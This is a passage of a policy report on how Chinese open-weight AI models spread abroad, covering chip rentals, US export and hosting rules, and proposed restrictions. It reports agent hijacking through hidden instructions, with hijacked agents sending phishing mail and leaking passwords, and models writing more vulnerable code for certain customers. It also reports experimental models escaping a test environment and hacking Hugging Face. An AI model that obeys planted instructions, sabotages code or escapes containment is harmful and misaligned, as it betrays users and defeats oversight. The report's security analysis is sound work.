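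Ethiopia is her main example. In 2006 ZTE offered the country $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit for a national network, without demanding that it open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had given up so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and a second Chinese supplier, Huawei, to regain some.

Sharma accepts that a file of weights is very different from a Huawei switch, since its owner can copy it, run it anywhere and keep it forever. The dependence she describes is on future releases. AI models become outdated within months, so a ministry that has built its services on Kimi will want the next version, which only Moonshot can supply. Beijing is already considering limits on foreign access to China's best models.

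How much power this gives China depends on what the ministry would lose by going elsewhere. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by 84 days on 3 December 2026. A country that lost access to new Chinese weights could keep using K3.1 Pro until an American open-weight model overtook it. If the gap stayed the same, the country would end up about 84 days further behind the best closed models. That would be inconvenient, but a much smaller loss than a mobile network suffers when its supplier stops sending spare parts. The country would lose much more if American companies stopped releasing competitive open-weight models.

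Switching to another model also takes work, up to six months for one that DoorDash had embedded in a larger system. But Sharma calls today's dependence shallow, because a ministry can still choose to retrain an American model next quarter. She expects the dependence to deepen if customised models, software tools and trained engineers build up around Chinese model families faster than users can move away. Popularity may speed this up. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. So far, though, the changes of leader on OpenRouter suggest that users of open models have switched often.

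A threat to withhold the next release is also weak because Beijing can't easily aim it at one country, which Sharma's comparison leaves out. Huawei can refuse to sell to one country and keep selling to its neighbours. But once Moonshot publishes weights on Hugging Face, anyone can pass them on. To keep them from Kenya, Beijing would have to stop publication for everyone, which would also hurt friendly countries and Chinese developers. A licence could exclude Kenyan users, but Moonshot would struggle to enforce it there. Beijing would have more power over individual countries if developers replaced open publication with private deals or access through their own servers.

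### Whether the model brings Chinese chips and clouds

China could also gain if foreign users of its models also bought its hardware. Tan notes that wider use abroad could open new markets for Chinese chips and cloud services. Chinese semiconductor exports were 122% higher by value in June 2026 than a year earlier, and exports of computing equipment were up 53%. Those figures cover all semiconductors and computers during a worldwide investment boom, so they don't show that Qwen or DeepSeek contributed to the increases.

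Malaysia came closest to buying a complete Chinese package of model and chips. In 2025 the government announced a "sovereign AI" system that would run DeepSeek on Huawei's chips, but withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma sees this as evidence of how China combines its products. It also shows that a large chip purchase is easy to see, so Washington could object to the Huawei hardware much more easily than to a download of DeepSeek's weights.

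Singapore's SEA-LION is a more typical use of open weights. AI Singapore built one version on Qwen, but Southeast Asia's main regional models have deliberately used both American and Chinese bases. AI Singapore publishes its models, so whoever runs them supplies the chips. Using Qwen doesn't require Chinese hardware, so a Singaporean bank can run the model on Nvidia servers in its own building or on a machine rented from Amazon.

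In Egypt, Huawei opened a group of cloud data centres and launched an Arabic language model at the same time. The computing runs on servers that Huawei controls. Because the cloud and the model came together, the case isn't evidence that a free model leads customers to a Chinese cloud. It looks more like the old telecom business, in which a Chinese company builds infrastructure abroad and then keeps a relationship with its users.

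Sharma finds that Africa's national AI projects rely heavily on American clouds and grants. Colville and colleagues report that start-ups in Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria have built chatbots on Chinese open models. These may be largely different projects from the ones Sharma describes. But an African company that runs DeepSeek on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud is renting chips from an American company, and most of those chips are designed by Nvidia or by the cloud company itself.

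DeepSeek is trying to tie its models more closely to Chinese chips. In August 2025 it released a model in a number format that it said was "designed for the next generation of domestically produced chips". Eight Chinese chipmakers had its newest model running on the day it came out in the spring of 2026. If many users chose DeepSeek and it ran best on Huawei's chips, they would have a reason to buy those chips.

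For now, foreigners who run Chinese models have little reason to switch to Chinese chips. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on rented Nvidia H200 and B200 chips and matched DeepSeek's published score on a difficult science test. Sharma says that adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes days. Moonshot helped write the software that runs Kimi K3 on other companies' hardware. A Chinese developer that wants many foreign users has to support the chips they already own, which works against any plan to make its models depend on Chinese chips.

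People and money may create stronger ties than the weights do. DeepSeek's staff helped the Malaysian company Zetrix build NurAI. Zetrix also set up a cooperation centre with a company owned by the government of the Chinese province of Guangxi. Colville and colleagues put Guangxi's funding at 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion). Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. American companies run similar programmes. Engineers who learn on Huawei's systems may later recommend them. But the training needs Huawei's instructors and equipment, and an American host that serves Qwen contributes nothing to it.

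### Who controls a downloaded copy

The host of a Chinese model can change almost everything about how it behaves. The host can train it further, give it different instructions, connect it to a search engine, filter its answers or replace it with another model. The same weights can therefore produce different political answers on different hosts. In a safety audit of Kimi K3, Anzen Research warned that some of the audit's figures for refusals and knowledge partly measured the provider's filters.

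Some developers have used this freedom to serve another government. In early 2025, models that Indian companies built on DeepSeek refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. Colville and colleagues also tested a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen2.5. When asked about abuses in prisons that the UAE ran in Yemen, it gave the facts in English but in Arabic called them unreliable. In these cases the local developer decided what to hide, though Beijing may welcome the spread of censorship in general.

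The Chinese government can't switch off a downloaded copy. It can order Moonshot to remove the files from Hugging Face, but hosts that already have them can keep serving the model. A copy on an American server can run without contacting Moonshot, and it sends no prompts to China unless someone has connected it to a Chinese service. That makes a model easier to isolate than telecom equipment, which usually needs maintenance and software updates from its maker.

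The House chairmen find this too reassuring. They warn that developers can adapt and rename a Chinese model and build it into other products, "each carrying the original model's training and behavior" without revealing where it came from. They also argue that a company that adopts such a model takes on its developer's priorities and assumptions, and that ordinary tests may miss the resulting risks. The censorship results support their concern about political content, and some evidence supports their concern about security.

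*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that researchers found that Alibaba's programming model, Qwen3-Coder, wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. When they told it that the customer was a US defence contractor, its code was 19% more likely to be hackable. If 20 of every 100 programs would otherwise have been hackable, a relative increase of 19% would raise the number to about 24. Testers would miss this difference if they didn't tell the model who the customer was.

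*DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, describes a similar result. In a study by the American security company CrowdStrike, DeepSeek's models tended to write flawed code when prompts mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, particularly repressed minorities. FDD suggests that this may be intentional, but the finding doesn't establish that. Training a model to avoid certain subjects could also unintentionally make it work worse whenever they come up.

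Chinese models have also been easier to turn against their users. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an AI agent reads. In simulated tests, agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on the best American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. Running the model on an American server doesn't remove this weakness. But CAISI later found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may resist hijacking better than other Chinese open models, so the problem probably comes from insufficient safety training, which developers can improve.

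Hosts and users can reduce these risks by checking code before using it, removing the customer's name from prompts and limiting what an agent may do. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, recommended in June that the Commerce Department set out good practice in security testing for cloud companies that run models from untrusted developers. Such measures work only if people know which model they are running, and programmers who used Composer 2 didn't know at first that it was based on Kimi.

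China doesn't automatically gain from a flaw that is copied along with a model's weights. Someone has to find the vulnerable program and attack it, and a criminal in another country could do so as easily as a Chinese spy. A flaw could give Beijing reliable control only if its agents knew which words trigger the flaw and which systems contain the model. The published studies show harmful tendencies in the weights but don't show that anyone in China can direct them.

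A Chinese company has much more control over a model on its own servers than over copies that others run. If China and Japan clashed over the Senkaku Islands, for example, Moonshot could add the subject to its filter and change the answers on its website and API the same day. Copies on American servers would keep answering as before. Moonshot could train the new official line into its next model, but it would reach users of the American copies only after the host installed the new weights, which the host could test or alter first.

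Foreign hosting lets China spread a fixed political slant and sustains some demand for the next release. It doesn't let Beijing change answers during a crisis, read foreign customers' prompts or cut off a particular user. To do those things, Beijing needs the requests to go to servers that a Chinese company controls, and the company needs enough chips to answer them.

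## What still needs compute that Chinese developers control

A foreign host that has downloaded Kimi K3 can sell access to the model indefinitely, but it can't produce K4. Moonshot has to do that on chips it owns or rents. Chinese developers also need computing power to serve models whose weights they haven't published and to run their own apps. Some of that power comes from data centres outside China, where a new American rule limits what they can rent.

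### Training the next model

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, because the software also has to work out how to adjust each weight:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Suppose Moonshot trained K3, which uses 104 billion parameters for each token, on 36 trillion tokens, as many as the Qwen-based model that People's Daily described. Training keeps chips busier than serving customers does, so 40% of full speed is a reasonable guess. The final training run would then take:

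- 6 × 104 billion × 36 trillion = 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations
- divided by 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each H100 = 650,000 days of work for one chip
- spread over 90 days = about 7,200 H100s

That is fewer than the 11,000 H100s that K3.1 Pro's traffic on OpenRouter might need. But the final run is only part of the work. Developers first train many smaller models to compare designs, and some of those attempts fail. After the final run, they have the model try programming and office tasks over and over, and train it on the results. This other work can easily use more computing power than the final run.

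Third-party hosts do almost none of this work for Moonshot. Fireworks runs models that its customers have customised, but those models start from already published weights.

K4 will probably need far more chips than K3 did. Chen (2026) wrote in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot was planning a significantly larger model and looking for more Nvidia Blackwell chips, a generation that includes the B200 and B300. If K4 used twice as many parameters per token and twice as much training text, its final training run would take four times as much arithmetic as K3's, which would require about 29,000 H100s for 90 days.

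### Launches, closed models and the developer's own apps

Hosts can't run a model until they have its weights, and demand often peaks before then. Moonshot unveiled K3 about ten days before it published the weights, and on the third day it stopped taking new subscriptions. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) attributed the pause to surging demand and a shortage of computing power. Fireworks had plenty of chips that week but couldn't run K3 without the weights. The pause shows that Moonshot had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted to subscribe, but it doesn't prove that export controls caused the shortage, since American companies have also restricted use after popular launches.

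DeepSeek had a similar problem in February 2025, when it stopped API customers from adding money to their accounts for almost three weeks because its servers were short of capacity. Those customers were better off than Moonshot's, because DeepSeek had already published R1 and other companies were selling access to it.

If a developer never publishes a model's weights, its own computing capacity permanently limits how much customers can use the model. For much of 2026, Alibaba sold its best Qwen models only through its own services, so a customer in Germany could use them only as much as Alibaba's chips allowed. A developer could license a closed model privately to a foreign cloud and run it on the cloud's chips, but it would have to trust a foreign company with weights that are valuable mainly because nobody else has them.

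A Chinese developer also has to run its own apps. Users can't get the Kimi app, with its saved conversations and built-in tools, from Fireworks. Foreign hosts serve few people inside China, where public AI services have to register with the regulator and the main American ones are unavailable. A developer draws on the same supply of chips for domestic users, foreign API customers and training, so domestic demand can limit its reach abroad. Third-party hosts can take over many of the foreign API customers, which leaves more chips for domestic users and training.

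### Renting chips in Indonesia, Malaysia and Japan

Chinese companies have made up part of their shortage by renting chips abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (May 2026), a Washington think tank, described more than $21 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Chinese customers had reserved much of the computing power on contracts of five to seven years. Carnegie also counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. US law allowed such rentals at the time.

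*Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the data-centre services company Introl, describes two of the larger deals. The Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent got the use of 15,000 through Datasection, a Japanese provider, in contracts worth $1.2 billion. Since a Blackwell chip does at least twice the arithmetic of an H100, Tencent's 15,000 are equivalent to at least 30,000 H100s, about three times the computing power of the H200s delivered to any one large internet company.

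Both offshore renting and third-party hosting put Chinese models on Nvidia chips outside China, but a different company controls the work.

| | Third-party host | Chinese company renting chips abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the chips run | The host | The Chinese company |
| Models it can run | Published ones, unless the developer shares others | Any, including unreleased ones |
| Can it train the developer's next model? | No | Yes |
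| Who sees the requests and bills the customer | The host | The Chinese company |
| How the developer could lose the capacity | The host switches to another model | The landlord ends the contract or Washington refuses a licence |

Rented servers in Malaysia can do nearly everything that servers in Shanghai can. Moonshot could use them to train K4, serve K4 before release, or run its own API for customers in Singapore. But the company that owns the servers depends on American chips and can end the rental.

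### The American rule on remote access

Until November 2026, American export rules covered the sale of a chip but not the rental of its computing power. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. An exporter could therefore need a licence to ship a chip to Shanghai but none to ship it to a Malaysian data centre that would rent it to a company in Shanghai.

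The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to the chips used for rented computing. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips abroad needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power "to or for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba therefore counts as Chinese. The rule also covers indirect access, so a Chinese company can't avoid it just by renting through a middleman.

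A "significant" amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has roughly 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. INF Tech's Indonesian chips come to at least six times the threshold, and Tencent's to at least forty times.

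With 750 H100s, the K3-sized training run above would take more than two years. Inference is easier to fit under the threshold, which would allow about 46 copies of K3 at 16 H200s each. A developer might also try to spread its service over several small data centres, since copies of a model can work independently, while the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results. But Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts data centres together if they share resources and balance work between them, as a large online service normally would.

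The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were doing so before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get one or "face future export restrictions". Many of the five-to-seven-year contracts in South-East Asia could therefore be in doubt long before they end. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so the rule may be challenged in court.

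BIS hasn't banned offshore renting. It will consider licence applications case by case, and it exempts the commercial recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use. The exemption matters to companies such as Tencent and ByteDance, which run huge recommendation systems. It may be hard to police, because the same chips can switch between running a recommendation system and a language model within a day.

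A larger gap is in the United States. Moving a chip from California to Ohio isn't an export, and BIS describes the new restrictions as applying to overseas data centres. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A Chinese developer shut out of Malaysian data centres could in principle rent the same chips in Ohio, though American landlords and banks may now be unwilling to take the risk.

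Suppliers have reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Banks reportedly paused related loans. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of its findings, *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that business may resume once BIS starts deciding on licences.

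### Whether the rule reaches foreign hosts of Chinese models

A host that serves a Chinese model on its own account probably doesn't need a licence. When Fireworks runs Kimi for an American software company, Fireworks uses its computing power for its own business and supplies it to that customer. Moonshot developed Kimi but has no control over Fireworks's chips. The licence test depends on who receives the computing power, and BIS withdrew its separate control on model weights in the same rule.

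The words "to or for" make some cases harder to judge. If a host pays Moonshot a share of its sales, Moonshot gains money but no access to the chips, so the payment alone probably wouldn't trigger the requirement. But if Moonshot sold subscriptions on its own website and paid a foreign host to answer the requests, the host would be providing computing power for Moonshot, even though it ran only published weights.

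Whether a host needs a licence may also depend on its customers. An inference company in Frankfurt that sold large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies might need one whether they used Chinese or American models.

Some foreign hosts face another obstacle because exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Singaporean host would therefore need its supplier to get a licence for new chips even if it served only Singaporean customers, while an American host in Singapore could expand more easily.

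The rule may push more foreign use of Chinese models towards independent hosts. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may move training to China and run inference overseas. The rule covers chips for running models as well as training them, so a developer's own overseas service would need a licence above the threshold. The developer could avoid this by publishing the weights for others to run on their own servers, but it would lose control of the service and much of the income.

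### How slower releases would reduce reach abroad

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

If development time depended only on computing power, a doubling from six months to 12 would mean that about half of the chips Moonshot uses to develop models are abroad. The share would be larger if extra chips can't speed up some of the work. For example, if two of the six months are fixed and four depend on chips, those four would have to grow to ten for the total to reach 12, which means losing 60% of the computing power.

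This forecast assumes a complete cut-off, which the rule doesn't impose. Moonshot might get licences, rent smaller amounts or find more chips in China. There may also be far more restricted chips in China than official sales account for. Nanos and colleagues estimate the total at over 1.5 gigawatts, or about 750,000 chips at two kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so the gap suggests that servers passed through other countries. But the trade category also includes ordinary servers, so it is a poor guide to the number of AI chips.

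Even so, a doubling would matter for foreign users. By Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days behind the best closed models, and the lag grows daily until a better open model appears. If Moonshot released a model every six months, always 64 days behind, its newest weights would trail by 155 days on average. With a release every 12 months, the average would be about 247 days, and users would be 429 days behind just before each new model arrived. Smaller updates like K3.1 Pro, which came three months after K3, would reduce the lag, as would releases from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, unless the same shortage slowed them too.

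Some foreign users would hardly notice. Airbnb, for example, can keep running its assistant on the Qwen weights it already has. Programmers who use routers change models more quickly. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, whose name suggests a release on 17 October, was far ahead of every other model on OpenRouter by the end of November, but those customers could switch to another model just as quickly.

Chinese developers therefore keep much of their reach abroad only as long as they keep publishing competitive models, and they need chips under their own control to develop those models. To overtake K3.1 Pro, an American company would have to release an open-weight model as good as the best closed model available in early September 2026. Hosts could then load it onto the chips that now run Kimi, and many of their customers could switch by changing only the model's name in their requests.

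## How Washington and Beijing could restrict foreign hosting

A Chinese model runs on foreign servers only if its developer publishes the weights and a company abroad is allowed to run them. Beijing has power over the developers and Washington over many of the hosts, and in 2026 both governments considered using that power.

### Why US export rules leave out published weights

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces, require exporters to get a licence to ship an H200 to Shanghai. *Part 734* of the regulations sets out what they cover: everything in the United States, American-made items anywhere, and foreign products that contain enough controlled American technology. The rules would normally apply to a copy of Kimi K3 on a server in Ohio, even though a Chinese company trained the model. But Part 734 excludes published information and software.

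Under *§ 734.7*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, unclassified technology or software is "published" when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Kimi K3 seems to qualify, because anyone can download it from Hugging Face and pass it on. Its licence mainly limits who may sell access, not who may have a copy. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) report that Chinese legal scholars read the American rules the same way. Cheung and Wang themselves conclude that Washington currently has no legal tool for controlling weights.

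Export rules would be a poor fit for hosting even without this exclusion. A company in Ohio that runs Kimi for a customer in Texas normally exports nothing. Foreign customers are a harder case. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it temporarily switched both models off worldwide. The department was treating access to a hosted model as an export, which is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier guidance that export rules don't cover computing capacity provided through the cloud.

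BIS could try to narrow the exclusion. Part 734 describes how far the bureau has chosen to use its authority, which may extend further, and BIS already sets extra conditions for published encryption code. But a narrower exclusion could face a First Amendment challenge. *Banning What Beats Us* (polispandit, 2026) describes how a federal court ruled about 30 years ago that source code is protected speech, after which the government backed down. Courts might treat weights differently, because people can't read trillions of numbers as they would a program. Even if a new US export rule survived in court, it couldn't stop Moonshot from uploading its weights in Beijing.

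### Tools that reach the host

The Entity List is the penalty that officials threaten most often, but it would do little to stop hosting. It restricts exports to the organisations on it, but Americans can still use models that those organisations have published. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025, yet Amazon added Z.ai's GLM 4.7 to Bedrock a year later. If Commerce listed Moonshot, the company would find it harder to buy American chips or get private technical help from American hosts, but Fireworks could probably keep serving Moonshot's Kimi models.

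Treasury sanctions go further, because they forbid Americans to do business with a named company. If Moonshot were sanctioned, a host that pays it a share of sales would clearly violate the sanctions. It is less clear whether running DeepSeek V4 would violate sanctions on DeepSeek, because the MIT licence lets a host download and sell the model without dealing with the company.

The most flexible tool is the Commerce Department's Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) programme, which lets the department block technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, including China, if it finds a risk to national security. A former State Department official argues in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that Commerce could use ICTS to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs, and describes two precedents.

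In June 2024 Commerce banned the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. It reasoned that Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and that antivirus software has privileged access to its users' computers. Commerce could ban Moonshot's products in the same way. But a court might find the danger harder to see, because a downloaded copy of Kimi needs no further contact with Moonshot, whereas Kaspersky's software depends on regular updates from the company.

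The other precedent is the January 2025 rule on connected vehicles. It banned a defined type of technology if a company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction had designed, developed or supplied it. A similar rule for AI could cover all Chinese developers at once, including those that give their models away. It could also ban some uses and allow others.

Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official and expert on such controls, doubts that the courts would let the government prohibit the simplest use, in which a company downloads a model and runs it without any deal. According to the technology newsletter Interconnected, he suggests that a download could count as an exempt transfer of "information". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind both sanctions and ICTS, does not allow the president to regulate the exchange of informational materials. In 2020 federal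 judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok partly because of this exemption.

A paid hosting contract is much easier to block. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to make an agreement with Moonshot, and a host that has signed one can hardly argue that no transaction is taking place. Interconnected argues that earning revenue this way opens Moonshot to regulation.

| Tool | Running downloaded weights with no deal | Hosting under a contract with the developer |
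|---|---|---|
| Export Administration Regulations | Excluded while the weights count as published | The weights stay excluded, but unpublished American technology sent to the developer may need a licence |
| Entity List | Not restricted | Sending the developer controlled American technology needs a licence, but paying it is not restricted |
| Treasury sanctions | Unclear | Forbidden |
| ICTS ban | Possible on paper, but open to challenge in court | Much easier to forbid |
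| Procurement ban | Forbidden for federal agencies, and for contractors if the ban covers them | Same |

Sanctions on Moonshot would therefore affect the hosts that had agreed to pay it. Large American hosts would have to stop selling K3, because they couldn't lawfully make the agreement its licence requires. They could switch to DeepSeek V4 the same day. Hosts too small to need an agreement, and companies that use K3 only internally, would be in the same uncertain position as DeepSeek's hosts. The threat of sanctions gives American cloud companies a reason to prefer Chinese models they can license for free, and Chinese developers a reason not to charge.

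Washington has less power over foreign hosts. An American ban would probably cover the American data centres of a Dutch company like Nebius, but a German customer could still use Kimi on a server in Europe. Washington could press European hosts through their supply of Nvidia chips, for example by adding conditions to export licences. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights at "the right chokepoints", and chips are the obvious one. Under such licences, allied governments would have to accept American decisions about which software their companies may run.

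### From the defence act to the House report

Washington has gone furthest in restricting the government's own use of Chinese AI. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. The House China committee's leaders from both parties had already proposed barring all federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries (Baksh and Friedman, 2025, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*). In July 2026 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Secretary for a ban that would include contractors. He warned that developers could hide back doors in the weights and that "auditing produces limited assurances" (Semafor, *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*).

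Procurement bans can affect more than government work. A software company that sells to both the Pentagon and private customers might drop Chinese models altogether, because running two versions of a product is expensive. But Airbnb could keep using Qwen, and Fireworks could keep serving Kimi to private companies.

The Trump administration threatened wider action after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 that July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale, covert distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Both men objected to how Moonshot had built K3. A penalty for distillation could still disrupt hosting, but it would target the developer's conduct, regardless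 of the risks of running the model.

Companies responded within days. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir and others published a letter asking policymakers to preserve access to models that companies can download and run themselves, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Nearly 200 American start-ups also opposed broad restrictions. Anthropic didn't sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 27 July that the company opposed a blanket ban. He wanted controls based on what a model can do and how people could misuse it, along with tighter chip controls. The same day, China's commerce ministry rejected the distillation accusations and threatened countermeasures, and Moonshot published K3's weights.

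By mid-October the administration still had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). One difficulty, according to the website Lawfare, is that American companies increasingly rely on models from the laboratories officials want to punish. The administration also reportedly considered an order on hosts' liability. In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a nonbinding advisory on Chinese AI.

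The bills in Congress mostly address distillation or competition from Chinese models. One would let American laboratories share information about distillation attempts without breaking antitrust law. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed to the House a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which also concerns the copying of American models. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). None of these would by itself bar an American company from hosting Qwen.

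The House chairmen's report of 20 November made 12 recommendations. Those that Smalley lists include:

- an American initiative to build open-weight models
- a standard for where models come from
- an "AI bill of materials", which is a list of the models and other components inside a product
- systematic government testing of Chinese models
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure

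Cursor's users might have learned from the bill of materials that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. The ban would cover some important users, such as a power company running its control systems, but ordinary commercial hosting would remain legal. The chairmen strongly advised companies against Chinese models, but none of the measures on this list would forbid all companies to use them.

Three days later Commerce did add companies to the Entity List, but they were in the chip trade. They were Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, and six others in South-East Asia. At the start of December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* judged that American technology controls would most likely follow a muddled course between a deal with China and strict enforcement, partly because the White House fears Chinese retaliation. That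 makes a broad hosting ban less likely soon, although sanctions on a single company would take little preparation.

### Whether Washington should restrict hosts

The main security argument for restrictions is that hosting a model on an American server doesn't change its weights, so its political slant and tendency to write vulnerable code remain. The former official in Just Security adds that the models are hard to keep out of sensitive work, since code that a start-up writes with them may later end up with a defence contractor. Large cloud providers also do little public testing. Microsoft is the only one of them that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, and it now states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

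Supporters also expect companies to ignore the risk if the government leaves the choice to them. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at FDD, told Smalley that companies and utilities will put a lower initial cost ahead of security. A restriction could also help American developers of open-weight models, who have to compete with free Chinese models. It would also cut off any share of sales that American hosts pay to Moonshot.

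The practical objection to a ban is that it would come too late for models that companies have already downloaded. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks how a ban would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Regulators would have to decide how much retraining turns Qwen into an American model. If no amount were enough, the ban would cover a large part of the world's public derivatives. If a little were enough, companies could avoid the ban cheaply.

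American companies also use these models to defend themselves against cyberattacks. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Uren describes how the company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. The model processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, and no sensitive data left the company's systems. An American open-weight model might also have worked, so the case mainly shows the value of open weights.

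Companies on both sides have strong commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to the hosts, Dell sells them servers, and Microsoft earns money when customers use Kimi through Foundry. Unsurprisingly, all three signed the July letter. American laboratories that sell closed models would gain if Chinese models disappeared. Uren cites a source, described by Axios as close to the Trump administration, who said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Amodei took a milder position in public.

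If the US government is most worried about prompts reaching China, American hosting solves that problem, and banning it would be a mistake. Customers in Brazil who now use an American host, for example, might switch to Moonshot's own API, which would give Moonshot their money and data. If the government is more worried about the weights themselves, it can reduce that risk by testing models and publishing the results.

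Several critics of a ban therefore prefer testing. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes requiring every model, Chinese or American, to pass tests for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of human control before companies can sell it in the United States. The administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The former State Department official estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular government testing, including of Chinese models. Commerce could turn the results into voluntary standards, which agencies could then write into contracts, as they did with rules on protecting sensitive government information. An ICTS ban on particular models or uses would come last, with evidence to support it if someone challenged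 it in court.

Any such scheme would depend on hosts, because a developer in Beijing can ignore an American test. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also emphasises the role of companies that provide access to models, in arguing against export controls that fail to achieve their aims. A host can monitor customers, filter answers and withdraw a model. Requiring hosts to do these things would cover most companies that rent access to K3, but would do much less about small models, which people can run on their own laptops.

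### Beijing's talks with developers

Chinese officials were discussing their own limits before K3 came out. In June and early July 2026, the commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Three people described the talks to Reuters, whose report ran in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The talks covered closed and open models, including unreleased ones, though two of the sources said any limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed making it a national security offence to leak or steal proprietary AI technology.

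Part of the motive was fear of what advanced models can do. The sources said officials worried about Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A Chinese model with similar abilities would be useful to the Chinese state but dangerous in the hands of criminals, who can quickly remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Uren doubts Beijing will tolerate open-weight releases of such models for long.

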